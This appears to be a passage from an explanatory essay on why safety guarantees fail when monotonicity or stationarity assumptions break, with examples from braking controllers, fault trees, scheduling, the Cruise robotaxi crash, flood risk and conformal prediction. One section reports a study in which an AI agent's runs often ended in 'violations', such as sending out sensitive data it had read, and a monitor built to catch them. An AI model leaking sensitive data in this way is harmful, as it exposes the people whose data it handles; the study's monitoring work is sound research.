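The result depends on how quickly the camera's performance declines with distance. If the chance of detection at distance d is 1 − d/40, the greater distance is again safer, with 64.1% from 13 metres and 64.8% from 14.

A lower speed can be more dangerous too. In another of their examples, the car brakes gently when it is more than 11 metres from an obstacle and hard at 11 metres or less, and it detects the obstacle half the time at any distance. Starting 20 metres away, it avoids a collision 50% of the time at 9 metres per second, but only 34.4% of the time at 8. After one step, the faster car is 11 metres away and can brake hard, while the slower one is 12 metres away and can still only brake gently.

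Ranking a system's states by their actual probability of harm always makes state monotonicity true. But the calculation is meant to find that probability, so the assumption is useful only if ranking the states by something easy to measure, such as distance, gives the same order.

### How often the assumption held

For the full-scale braking model, Cleaveland and colleagues tested how well a neural network detected a parked car in a driving simulator, then simulated 300 approaches from 160 metres at 20 metres per second. The moving car crashed in 20 of them, which puts the true chance of a collision between 4% and 10% with 95% confidence. The trimmed models consistently gave a lower chance of safety than these simulations, so their estimates were conservative in practice, and they ran about ten times faster than the untrimmed models. For a system of water tanks that must neither overflow nor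 run dry, trimming made some calculations up to a hundred times faster.

The full-scale models had too many strategies to check one by one, so Cleaveland and colleagues built two small models and tested every strategy for each pair of states that the trimming relied on.

| Small model | Strategies | Lowest chance of safety in the full model | After trimming | Pairs whose order held under every strategy |
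|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking car | 11,664 | 98.6% | 99.0% | 15 of 17 |
| Water tank | 1,024 | 26.1% | 30.3% | 2 of 5 |

For the car's two remaining pairs, the assumed order held under only 50% and 66% of strategies. Those states were probably close to the points where the controller changes how hard it brakes. For the tank's other three pairs, the order held under 81% to 93% of strategies.

In both small models, trimming made the system look safer than the full model did. It lowered the car's calculated worst-case collision risk from 1.4% to 1.0%. This doesn't contradict the results for the large models, which came from a different comparison. Dividing distances and speeds into cells already makes a model pessimistic about the real system, and in the large models that pessimism was probably greater than the error from trimming. An engineer can't count on it being greater in a new system,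 and the theorem no longer applies if even one pair used in the trimming is in the wrong order.

### A tank that surges when the machine stops

Intervention monotonicity fails in the pressure tank if stopping the machine causes a surge. Suppose the pressure briefly rises by 6 whenever the machine stops after a run, and then returns to its previous level. The operator follows the original rule and stops the machine when the pressure reaches 96. The pressure then peaks at 102 and the tank bursts. The gauge was right and the machine behaved as it always does, so only line 4 of the proof was false.

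By the time the pressure reaches 96, the operator has no safe action left, because another run would take it to 100. The tank has not failed yet, but failure is now unavoidable, as it was for the car two feet from the wall.

To repair the rule, the operator has to make sure before each run that stopping will still be safe afterwards:

(p + 4) + 6 < 100, which means p < 90.

From 60, the machine now runs eight times instead of nine. The last run starts at 88 and ends at 92, and the surge on stopping peaks at 98. The new invariant is that the pressure after every run is below 94, which leaves room for a surge of 6. Intervening late is still dangerous, but the rule ensures that the intervention comes early enough.

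A weaker intervention may also be safer than a stronger one. Suppose the machine has a slow shutdown, which adds a final 4 to the pressure but causes no surge. At 95, an immediate stop takes the pressure to 101, while the slow shutdown takes it only to 99. An operator who always chooses the strongest intervention would burst a tank that the slow shutdown could keep intact.

### Safety valves and fault trees

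Engineers often calculate the risk of an accident with a fault tree, a diagram of how failures of individual parts combine to cause it. An AND gate in the diagram means that all the failures below it have to happen, and an OR gate that any one of them is enough. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, sets out when such a system is coherent. Let xᵢ be 1 if part i works and 0 if it has failed, and let Φ(x) be 1 if the whole system works and 0 if it fails. The system is coherent if:

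- every part makes a difference to Φ;
- Φ is 1 when all parts work and 0 when all have failed;
- Φ(x) ≥ Φ(y) whenever every part that works in y also works in x.

The last condition is component monotonicity. Jahanian illustrates its failure with a gas pipe. If the pipe leaks, a detector should close an isolation valve upstream of the leak. If the valve fails to close, gas escapes and explodes if something ignites it. If the valve closes, pressure builds behind it, and a relief valve should open to vent the gas. If the relief valve is stuck shut, the pipe can rupture next to a permanent source of ignition, causing an explosion. So with a stuck relief valve and nothing to ignite gas at the leak, the explosion happens only if the isolation valve works.

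Jahanian gives each of the four events (the leak, ignition and the failure of either valve) a probability of 5%. The chance of an explosion is then

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

With these numbers, the isolation valve has no effect on the total risk, because a leak leads to an explosion 5% of the time whether the valve closes or not. If the relief valve failed 10% of the time instead, replacing the isolation valve with a perfect one would increase the chance of an explosion from 0.4875% to 0.5%. The maintenance team would have to improve the relief valve first.

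Non-coherence can also invalidate the calculation. A standard formula for an upper limit on the risk treats the two routes to an explosion as independent. In a coherent system, it never underestimates the risk, but here it gives 0.0024997, slightly below the true value of 0.0025. The difference is negligible in this example, but Jahanian warns that it may be considerable in large fault trees.

A simple repair is to leave out the condition that the isolation valve works and count every leak with a stuck relief valve as an explosion. This gives a conservative estimate of about 0.0026. The simplified tree is coherent, so the standard limits apply to it again.

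### Faster tasks that delay the whole job

Computers that control brakes or aircraft have to finish their calculations before a deadline. When several processors share the work, speeding up individual tasks can make the whole job take longer, as *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies* (Graham, 1966) showed. An engineer who calculates how long the job takes with every task at its slowest may therefore underestimate the longest it can take.

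Harvey Mudd College's *Scheduling Anomalies* gives an example with nine tasks on three processors. Task 1 takes 3 units of time, tasks 2 to 4 take 2 each, tasks 5 to 8 take 4 each, and task 9 takes 9. Task 9 can't start until task 1 finishes, and tasks 5 to 8 can't start until task 4 finishes. A free processor always takes the lowest-numbered task that is ready. The job takes 12 units.

If task 4 takes 1 unit instead of 2, the whole job takes 16 units. In the original schedule, task 1 finishes at time 3 while task 4 is still running, so the free processor starts the long task 9 early. With the faster task 4, tasks 5, 6 and 7 are also ready at time 3. They occupy all three processors, and task 9 can't start until time 7. A computer with a deadline of 14 would pass the engineer's test and then miss the deadline because task 4 took less time.

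Extra resources can have the same effect. With the original task times, adding a fourth processor lengthens the job from 12 units to 15. With three processors, removing some of the constraints on task order lengthens it from 12 to 16.

Graham also proved how bad this can get. Changing from n processors to n′, shortening tasks, removing constraints and reordering the list can together multiply the total time by at most

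1 + (n − 1)/n′.

No smaller limit is valid in general. With three processors both before and after the changes, the factor is 5/3, so a job that takes 12 units in the test never takes more than 20 after them. A deadline of 20 would therefore be safe even though the individual times are not monotone.

*Dependency Graph Approach for Multiprocessor Real-Time Synchronization* (2018) describes three ways to deal with these anomalies. The computer can keep to the planned schedule and leave a processor idle when a task finishes early. It can do extra computation to use the spare time without causing an anomaly. Or the designer can accept a pessimistic limit that covers every possible schedule, such as Graham's. For computers that combine different kinds of processor, *A Timing-Anomaly Free Dynamic Scheduling on Heterogeneous Systems* (2026) calls scheduling without anomalies an open challenge and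 tries to solve it.

### The Cruise robotaxi

On the evening of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs what happened next from an investigation that Cruise commissioned. The robotaxi struck her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with the pedestrian trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries.

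The car was pulling over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that, despite its name, this term means only a stable, stopped condition and doesn't guarantee that the risk is as low as it could be. The car had already stopped, and the manoeuvre meant to reduce the risk added to the harm.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software decided whether to pull over or stay put based on the type of collision. It had classified this one as a side impact, for which it was designed to pull over. Cruise changed the software so that the car would have stayed put, and estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

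The immediate cause was therefore a failure to detect the danger. Cruise had not assumed that pulling over is always safer, and a car that had detected the pedestrian beneath it could have stayed where it was. But misclassifying the collision did so much harm because neither staying put nor pulling over is safe in every state. A stationary car may be hit from behind on a fast road, while a moving car may drag someone. If either response had been harmless in every state, the software could have chosen it without classifying the collision.

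Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, suggests that Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over because officials and the public had criticised its cars for blocking traffic. The investigation does not give this reason. He recommends that, after hitting a pedestrian, a robotaxi wait for a remote operator's confirmation before moving. The robotaxi did contact its remote operators, but it was already moving by the time they connected.

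### AI agents at "mild" and "critical" risk

People also assume state monotonicity when they use a scale of risk levels, because they expect a higher level to mean more danger. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tested such a scale on AI agents in *SAFETYDRIFT*. They ran an agent based on the language model Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, for a total of 357 runs. After each step they assigned one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. The level depended on the most sensitive data the agent had read, the most powerful kind of tool it had used and whether its actions were reversible. For example, reading sensitive data counted as mild, and running code after reading passwords or other credentials counted as critical. Sending something over the network after reading sensitive data counted as a violation if the agent couldn't undo it.

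The chance of a violation within the next five steps, estimated from the observed transitions between levels, was 46.3% starting from the mild level and only 29.5% starting from the critical one.

Dhodapkar and Pishori give two reasons. First, agents at the mild level went straight to a violation in 13% of steps, while those at the critical level stayed at that level in 93% of steps. Second, the figures combine tasks with very different violation rates. All 100 runs of research and communication tasks ended in a violation, compared with 3% to 4% of runs in system administration and debugging. Mild states came disproportionately from research and communication, while critical states were spread across all the types of task. They report that within each type, the higher levels were more dangerous, as expected. In research and communication tasks, for instance, the chance of a violation within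 five steps was 85.1% from the mild level and 96.9% from the elevated level.

The inversion therefore isn't evidence that an agent becomes safer when it moves from mild to critical. But a monitor that used only the level, and raised the alarm at critical but not at mild, would miss many of the cases most likely to end badly. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor also uses the type of task. In 72 test runs, it detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 11.8% of the safe runs. Some of the recorded violations may have been harmless, because the labels didn't reflect whether an agent had removed the sensitive details before sending an email.

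An agent can't unread a file, so its recorded exposure to sensitive data never goes down. The scale is therefore also monotone over time, but this doesn't mean that higher levels are more dangerous.

### Proofs without a single safe direction

A designer who doubts that one direction is always safer can check both ends of each uncertain quantity's range. If the danger rises or falls steadily with each quantity, the worst case is at some combination of these extremes, even when nobody knows which direction is more dangerous. Checking every combination for k quantities takes 2ᵏ calculations instead of one.

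Checking only the two ends of a range misses the worst case if it lies in between. Suppose task 4 in the scheduling example can take anything from 0.5 to 2 units. The whole job takes 15.5 units if task 4 takes 0.5, 16 if it takes 1, and 12 if it takes 2.

For a system with danger on both sides, the designer can use an order with a safe middle. Cleaveland and colleagues do this for their water tanks. They assume that moving the water level towards half full never reduces the chance of safety, and they don't compare levels on opposite sides of the middle. Such an order leads to two trigger levels, one for each danger.

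In the small tank model, this order always held near the top and bottom but was less reliable around the middle, and it can fail badly when the flows are uneven. Suppose a tank that holds 100 units loses 3 at each step and gains 40 whenever a faulty sensor reports that it is empty, which happens 40% of the time. Over four steps, the tank stays safe 69.1% of the time if it starts at 10, but only 47.5% if it starts at 40, because two fillings are then enough to make it overflow.

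Mixed monotone bounds work for many systems in which neither method is enough. The idea is to separate the effects that push the result up from those that push it down. The designer looks for a function g(x, y) that rises with x, falls with y and equals the system's own function when the two are the same, so that g(x, x) = f(x). For every x between a and b,

g(a, b) ≤ f(x) ≤ g(b, a).

The upper limit holds because replacing the first x in g(x, x) with the larger b, and then the second x with the smaller a, never lowers the value. The lower limit follows in the same way.

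Suppose the pressure tank has a relief valve that releases (p − 80)²/10 during each run when the pressure p is between 80 and 90. The pressure after a run is then

f(p) = p + 4 − (p − 80)²/10.

The result is 84 at both 80 and 90 but 86.5 at 85, so checking only the two ends would give a maximum that is too low. For the mixed monotone bound, let g(x, y) = x + 4 − (y − 80)²/10. The upper limit for the whole range is g(90, 80) = 94. This is valid and below 100, but it is much too high because it combines the highest starting pressure with the smallest release from the valve, which can't occur together.

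The designer can tighten the limit by dividing the range. Using two halves lowers the upper limit to 91.5, and using ten equal parts lowers it to 87.5, close to the true maximum. Each part needs its own calculation, so dividing each of six uncertain quantities into ten parts would require a million calculations. *Formal Synthesis of Control Strategies for Positive Monotone Systems* (2017) says the need to divide up the states severely limits existing methods for mixed-monotone systems with many dimensions.

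## Stationarity of the environment: whether past data still describe the system

Line 5 of the tank's proof used the same 4 and the same 100 at every step. The operator relies on a 4 that an engineer measured earlier, so the proof depends on the machine continuing to behave as it did during the measurements. The 100 may also change, for example if the walls corrode, but that would change the threshold rather than how the pressure moves.

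### What has to stay the same

Stationarity is a property of stochastic processes, which are sequences of random quantities such as a river's highest level in each year. Under the definition that the mathematician Khinchin gave in 1934, a process X is stationary if, for any times t₁, …, tₙ and any shift τ,

(X(t₁), …, X(tₙ)) and (X(t₁ + τ), …, X(tₙ + τ)) have the same joint distribution.

The river's level goes up and down, but the probabilities of the different levels stay the same.

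A stationary process can therefore be random. A machine that adds 12 instead of 4 in one run out of a thousand is unpredictable, but it is stationary if that rate never changes. A predictable process can also be non-stationary, such as a machine that adds 4 when new and 0.1 more for each year of its age.

Statistical methods often need a stronger property called exchangeability. Data are exchangeable if every ordering is equally probable, so that the order carries no information. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable. If the machine's surges tend to come in pairs, the process can still be stationary, but its records are not exchangeable.

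Some guarantees need very little stationarity. The rule that allows for a surge of 12 before every run needs only 12 to remain the maximum surge. A guarantee that includes a probability needs more, because someone has to estimate it from past data.

Suppose an engineer finds 10 surges in the records of 10,000 runs and estimates the surge rate at 0.1%. If wear had raised the rate steadily from 0.02% to 0.18% over those runs, the expected total would also be 10, but the machine would now surge almost twice as often as the engineer thinks. The records would typically show 3 surges in the first half and 7 in the second. This split would be weak evidence of wear, because 10 surges at a constant rate would divide at least that unevenly 34% of the time.

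Traffic engineers have the same problem when they estimate crash rates from near misses, which are much more common than crashes. Stationary models treat all extreme near misses as draws from one distribution. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation in peak over threshold* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the threshold between ordinary and extreme near misses vary with the traffic at three Canadian junctions.

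### The hundred-year flood

The hundred-year flood is the river level that has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any one year. Engineers estimate it from past floods and build defences to match. According to *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding*, British estimates of extreme rainfall, river flow, waves and storm surges assume stationarity. Mean sea level is the only variable that British engineers do not routinely treat as stationary.

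If pₜ is the chance of such a flood in year t, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one flood in N years is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N).

If the yearly chance of flooding stays at 1%, a house behind the defences has a 26% chance of flooding over a 30-year mortgage. If the yearly chance has already doubled to 2% and stays there, the 30-year chance is 45%. If it rises evenly from 1% in the first year to 2% in the thirtieth, the 30-year chance is 36%.

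It is hard to tell from past floods which of these is right. A 50-year record has a 61% chance of containing no flood of this size if the yearly chance is 1%, and a 36% chance if it is 2%.

### The dispute over "stationarity is dead"

In 2008 seven hydrologists declared that "stationarity is dead" because climate change was altering rainfall, evaporation and river flow. The phrase spread well beyond hydrology and drew several replies.

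Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, object that stationarity is a property of models, not of the physical world, which is always changing. This resembles Lee's view of determinism. They add that a process can be stationary even if its average varies at random. Suppose a river's yearly peak varies around an average with a standard deviation of 3, and that average varies independently from year to year with a standard deviation of 4. The peaks then have a constant standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the process is stationary. In their view, a model is non-stationary only if some of its statistics change as a deterministic function of time.

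Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, replied for the original group that the dispute is mostly a matter of semantics. River flow can combine a trend with stationary noise. The noise is then a useful stationary component, but the flow, which a dam has to withstand, is not stationary.

The practical objection is more serious. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, point out that a non-stationary model has more quantities to estimate, so its estimates vary more. The reduction in bias may outweigh the added variance if the model describes the change correctly, but both bias and variance can increase if it relies on unreliable projections. They therefore want a justified account of the change, such as records of how much of a river basin has become urban, before anyone uses such a model.

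Suppose a river's yearly peaks are independent and have a standard deviation of 1 metre, and an engineer with 50 years of records wants to know the average peak 30 years from now.

- Taking the average of the records gives a standard error of 0.14 metres if there is no trend.
- Fitting a straight line and extending it gives a standard error of 0.55 metres, with or without a trend.
- If the peaks are really rising by 1 centimetre a year, the average of the records is about 0.55 metres too low for the target year.

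The two methods are therefore about equally accurate when the true rise is 1 centimetre a year. The plain average is better for slower trends and the line for faster ones. But a standard significance test on these records would miss a rise of 1 centimetre a year more than four times out of five.

Serinaldi and Kilsby, in *Stationarity is undead* (2015), re-examined three published analyses of American rivers and found that the extra uncertainty in a non-stationary model can cancel any gain from using it. Where the form of the change is uncertain, they recommend a stationary model with a proper assessment of its uncertainty. Milly and colleagues accept that non-stationary models add variance, but warn against overlooking a real trend hidden in the noise. They want trend estimates to draw on climate physics as well as flood records, and they concede that nobody has yet found a suitable replacement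 for stationarity.

They also note that some critics would keep stationarity but widen the uncertainty to allow for climate change. If the future has a wider spread than the past, the distribution has changed, so this model is also non-stationary.

For a safety guarantee, understating the danger is worse than overstating it, and the plain average tends to understate it when peaks are rising. A designer can avoid predicting the trend by assuming an upper limit, for example that the yearly chance of a flood stays at or below 2% for 30 years. The 30-year risk is then at most about 45%, however the yearly chance varies within that limit. The limit still needs a justification, and for climate change much of that justification has to come from the projections that the critics distrust.

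In the United States, this choice affects engineers through official rainfall statistics. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) originally planned its new rainfall atlas, Atlas 15, in two volumes, one for current risks and one for future risks. In a pilot for Montana, NOAA used non-stationary statistics and climate-model projections. The Daily Herald reported that work on the projections had been on hold for months after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered a review. NOAA (2025) then described a single volume with a non-stationary method but only present-day estimates. Such an atlas can correct for change up to now, but an engineer designing a drain to last 50 years still needs an assumption about future rainfall.

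### How much coverage drift can cost

Conformal prediction, which Scarbro and colleagues used to turn a neural network's guess into a set of possible states, normally relies on exchangeability. Suppose a program predicts the tank's pressure, and an engineer has recorded the sizes of 99 past errors. If those errors and the next one are exchangeable, the next error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (smallest) to 100 (largest), so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. An interval that extends above and below the prediction by the 90th smallest recorded error therefore has a coverage, or probability of containing the true pressure, of at least 90%.

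The argument fails if recent errors tend to be larger than old ones. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a limit on how much coverage this can cost. They also let the engineer give each record i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. For independent data, their result implies that

coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 · Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · dᵢ, where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

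Here α is the intended miss rate, and dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution that produced record i and the one that will produce the next data point. The 2 comes from the proof, which compares the real sequence with a copy in which record i and the new point are swapped, so two positions change. If the distribution has not drifted, every dᵢ is 0 and the weights do not reduce coverage.

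Suppose the tank was repaired after the first 49 of the 99 records. The distribution of those 49 is at a distance of 0.2 from today's, and the distribution of the last 50 is the same as today's. With equal weights, each w̃ᵢ is 1/100, so the loss is at most 2 × 49 × 0.2 / 100, or 19.6 percentage points, and the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 70.4%. An engineer who knows the date of the repair can give the old records a weight of zero, which restores the 90% but leaves only 50 records.

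For gradual drift, the weights can shrink by a constant factor ρ with each step into the past. If the distance grows by at most ε per step, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). With ε = 0.0005 and ρ = 0.98, this bound is 5 percentage points. With ρ = 0.9 it falls to 1 point, but the past weights then add up to less than 9, which is too little for a 90% interval, so the method returns an interval of infinite width. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that even less extreme weights reduce the effective number of records, which makes the coverage more variable.

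After a sudden change k steps ago, the loss of coverage is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.98, the guaranteed coverage is only about 8% ten steps after the change and takes about 150 steps to return to 85%.

Barber and colleagues tested the method on Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999, with a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 85.2% of the true values on average, and much less during a long noisy period in the middle, while the weighted version covered 89.0% on average. When they shuffled the data, the ordinary method covered 89.9%, so the shortfall came from the order of the data.

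The loss adds to the miss rate, so it matters most for strict guarantees. A loss of 1 percentage point raises a 10% miss rate to 11%, but it raises a 0.1% miss rate to 1.1%, which is eleven times as high.

*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) extends these bounds to methods that score each record using only the records before it. For independent data, coverage is at least 1 − 2α − (2/n) · Σᵢ dᵢ. With α = 10%, this lower bound is only 80% even without drift.

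Weights that depend on the data are harder to handle. *Drift-Aware Spectral Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Streaming Data* (2026) notes that the distances in Barber and colleagues' bound must then be conditional on the weights, and that nobody can compute them from a single stream of data. It also discusses an earlier test on weather data in which the method covered 96.6% of the true values, although the theory guaranteed at most 65% for most of the run. The proof doesn't explain the higher coverage, so the result doesn't guarantee similar coverage on another stream.

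### How much harm can happen before an alarm

An operator could also keep the old rule and watch for signs of change. Every such detector has to trade false alarms against delay. Suppose the surge rate jumps from 0.1% to 1% of runs. The operator counts the surges in each block of 500 runs and raises the alarm at the end of a block if the count is high enough. If the jump comes at the start of a block, the averages are:

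| Surges needed for an alarm | Runs between false alarms | Runs from the change to the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,500 | 520 |
| 3 | 35,000 | 570 |
| 4 | 288,000 | 680 |

Under the old rule, two of the nine runs in each filling can burst the tank if the machine surges. With a surge rate of 1%, the first burst comes after about 450 runs on average, which is earlier than the average alarm in all three cases.

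Detectors that update after every run, such as the widely used CUSUM method, avoid waiting for the end of a block. They add up the evidence for a change and raise the alarm when the total passes a limit. When false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable average delay is approximately

ln(A) / D, where D = q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A is the average number of runs between false alarms, p is the old surge rate and q is the new one. D measures how much evidence of the change an average run provides. If the surge rate jumps from 0.1% to 1%, D is 0.014, so making false alarms ten times rarer eventually adds about 160 runs to the delay. If it jumps from 0.1% to 0.2%, D is 0.0004, and the same reduction in false alarms adds about 6,000 runs.

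Small changes can therefore do more damage before the alarm than large ones, because many more runs happen before the alarm, even though each run is less dangerous. At the same false alarm rate, and if the owner replaces each burst tank, the jump to 0.2% causes about four times as many extra bursts before detection as the jump to 1%.

### Certificates that allow for drift

Some methods guarantee an average for any sequence of data, however it drifts. Gibbs and Candès proposed one in 2021, which Barber and colleagues describe briefly. After each prediction, it adjusts the miss rate αₜ that it uses for the next interval:

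αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ · (α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ is a small constant. A miss makes the next interval wider, and a hit makes it slightly narrower. Adding up these equations over T steps gives

average miss rate − α = (α₁ − αₜ₊₁) / (γT), with t = T.

The value of αₜ stays close to the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the interval is infinite and can't miss, and above 1 it is empty and always misses. With γ = 0.01, the average miss rate over 10,000 steps is therefore within about 1 percentage point of the target, even if an adversary chooses the data. But the misses can cluster. With a target of 10%, 900 hits in a row can narrow the intervals so much that about 100 misses in a row follow, and the average miss rate over those 1,000 steps is still 10%.

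In *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026) use a guarantee about a model's recent errors to decide when to switch to a fallback. Their system, Drift2Act, monitors a deployed machine-learning model for drift and asks people to check a random sample of the model's last N decisions. From this sample, it calculates an upper limit on the average loss over all N decisions. If that limit exceeds a set tolerance, the system sends cases to the fallback instead of using the model's predictions, and may restore an older version of the model or retrain it.

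The theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true average loss over the last N decisions is at or below U at every time step. It requires losses between 0 and 1 and decisions chosen uniformly at random for checking, but no assumption about how the data drift. The checks can be expensive. If people check 200 decisions and find 4 errors, a standard 95% upper limit on the error rate from that one sample is about 10.7%, and a limit that must hold at every time step is higher.

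This guarantee covers average past risk, not the next decision. Suppose N is 1,000, the tolerance is 10%, and the model has been wrong 1% of the time. If the environment then changes so that every decision is wrong, the average over the last 1,000 decisions passes 10% only after about 90 wrong decisions. Until then, the theorem doesn't require the system to react. Late labels add to the delay. In tests on two image collections and an artificial data stream, Drift2Act came close to zero safety violations, but a violation there also meant too high a risk over a recent window. The guarantee is useful for a service that can tolerate some errors, but not for a system where a single failure is unacceptable, such as a tank that could burst.

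*Anytime Safe PAC Efficient Reasoning* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the risk of future decisions. Its method, B-PAC, sends each query either to a language model that reasons at length or to a cheaper one that answers directly, using the cheaper model's answer when its uncertainty score is below a cut-off. B-PAC tests whether a cut-off is safe by making imaginary bets that the loss stays below a tolerance ε. The wealth from these bets starts at 1, rises when the cheaper model does well and falls when it does badly. If the cut-off is unsafe, the bets are unfavourable, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the method therefore adopts a cut-off only after its wealth reaches 20.

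With probability at least 1 − α, the expected loss on a new query stays at or below ε at every time step. The basic theorem requires all queries to come independently from the same distribution. Otherwise, wealth earned on easy queries would still count after users switched to hard ones. Yu and colleagues also extend the method to non-stationary data. In both versions, the loss measures disagreement with the slower model, so it excludes mistakes that both models make. On one set of user queries, with a tolerance of 8%, the method used the slower model for 19% of queries and reduced the amount of generated text by 41%.

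### When the rule changes its own data

Stationarity can also fail because someone acts on the guarantee. Suppose the surge rate is 0.1% when the machine stops at 88 but 0.3% when it continues to 96, because the extra runs heat it up. The owner accepts a burst risk of up to 0.4% per filling. Using records from when the machine stopped at 88, the owner calculates that continuing to 96 would carry a risk of 0.2%, and changes the rule. In the new records the surge rate is 0.3%, which means a risk of 0.6%, so the owner goes back to stopping at 88. The recorded rate then returns to 0.1% after a while, and an owner who uses only the latest records will keep switching between the two rules forever.

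No outside event caused this drift, and each estimate was accurate for the rule that produced it. The error came from using records collected under one rule to predict the risk of another. Keeping a separate record for each rule solves the problem here, but the owner must first take the risk of trying the less cautious rule.

If feedback changes which cases arise but not what happens in each one, the designer may be able to correct for it. Barber and colleagues describe earlier methods that weight each record by its probability under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. Fannjiang and colleagues used such weights in a setting where the statistician controls which new cases arise. The correction needs a good estimate of this ratio, and it can't supply information about cases that never occurred under the old conditions.

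A rule may also determine which of its mistakes anyone sees. In B-PAC, the loss from using the faster model's answer can be measured only if the slower model answers the same query. If the method called the slower model only for doubtful cases, it would miss the mistakes made with confidence. So it also calls the slower model for a random share of the confident cases and weights each result by one divided by the probability of that call. If it checks 5% of these cases, each mistake it finds counts as 20.

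These random checks are safe because they replace the cheaper answer with one from the better model. The equivalent check for the tank would be an occasional run at 92 to see how often the machine surges there, but a surge during that run would burst the tank.

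## Stationarity of the threshold: whether the danger line stays where it was

The safety proof for the tank also needs the bursting pressure to stay at 100. Corrosion can lower that pressure without changing the gauge readings, so watching the gauge for drift won't detect this.

### Three quantities called a threshold

People use "threshold" to mean the point of harm (100 for the tank), the trigger level (96) or a written limit in a standard, a law or a company's policy. For example, under a written limit of 90, an inspector might fail any tank whose gauge ever reads higher.

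These quantities change for different reasons. Corrosion lowers the threshold, an engineer can reset the trigger level, and a committee can raise the written limit without making the walls any stronger.

### Why a written limit lies below the danger point

Reyes, Tizpaz-Niari and Kreinovich (2023), in *Over-Measurement Paradox*, explain why there is a gap between the written limit and the threshold. Suppose a standard required only that n radiation measurements all stay at or below the dangerous level q₀. Shielding is expensive, so builders stop adding it once the design passes, which leaves the highest measurement at q₀. If the measurements are independent draws from one distribution, the next one exceeds all the earlier ones, and therefore q₀, with probability 1/(n + 1). After 40 measurements that is about 2.4%, which is far too high for a lethal danger.

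The people who write the standard therefore choose a lower limit, L, such that

P(next value > q₀, given that all n measurements are at or below L) ≤ p₀,

where p₀ is the risk they accept. The published standard contains L and n but rarely q₀, so most readers take L for the dangerous level.

This causes trouble when someone takes more than n measurements. The average maximum of n normally distributed values with standard deviation σ is roughly σ√(2 ln n) above their mean, so it grows without bound as n increases. (The paper's formula mistakenly includes an extra factor of 0.577, but the conclusion is right.) Suppose the written limit is 3 standard deviations above the mean and the dangerous level is 5. With 40 measurements, a safe design has a 5.3% chance of exceeding the limit at least once. With 1,000 measurements, that chance is 74%, although the chance that any of them reaches the dangerous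 level is only about 0.03%.

Reyes and colleagues propose that standards set a separate limit for each number of measurements. In this example, a limit of about 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 measurements would keep the chance of failing a safe design at 5.3%.

Their real-world example is ITER, an international fusion reactor. Its designers simulated more situations than the standard required, and some results were over the limit. Reyes and colleagues call this one of the main reasons for the project's suspension. They assume that every measurement comes from the same distribution, but extra simulations may cover places where the average is higher, such as a gap in the shielding, and a high value there would reveal a real fault. They don't analyse the reactor's data, so it remains unclear whether the paradox or a real fault explains ITER's results.

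### A tank whose walls weaken

Suppose the walls corrode, so the bursting pressure starts at 100 and falls by 1 at each step. The old rule still runs the machine whenever the pressure plus 4 is below 100. A better rule runs the machine only if the pressure plus 4 is below the next step's bursting pressure.

| Step | Bursting pressure | Pressure under the old rule | Pressure under the tracking rule |
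|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 7 | 93 | 88 | 88 |
| 8 | 92 | 92 (burst) | 88 |
| 12 | 88 | – | 88 (burst) |

Under the old rule, the tank bursts at step 8, at a pressure of 92, which the original proof counts as safe. The tracking rule stops the machine at 88, but the tank still bursts at step 12, after the machine has been stopped for five steps. Stopping only holds the pressure constant, while the threshold keeps falling until it reaches 88.

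Let g(t) be the gap between the bursting pressure and the actual pressure at step t. If the bursting pressure falls by w per step and stopping lowers the actual pressure by v per step, then while the machine is off,

g(t+1) = g(t) − w + v.

If v is at least w, the gap never shrinks. If v is smaller, the gap closes after g/(w − v) steps, which here is 5/(1 − 0) = 5. So a safe rule needs a stopping action that lowers the danger at least as fast as the threshold falls. In line 4 of the original proof, it was enough that stopping never raises the pressure, which is this condition with w = 0.

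If the tank has a vent that releases 1 per step while the machine is off, the gap stays at 5 under the tracking rule, but only until step 95, when the pressure reaches zero. By step 100 the walls can't hold any pressure. A guarantee over an unlimited horizon therefore requires that the threshold eventually stop falling or that the owner replace the tank.

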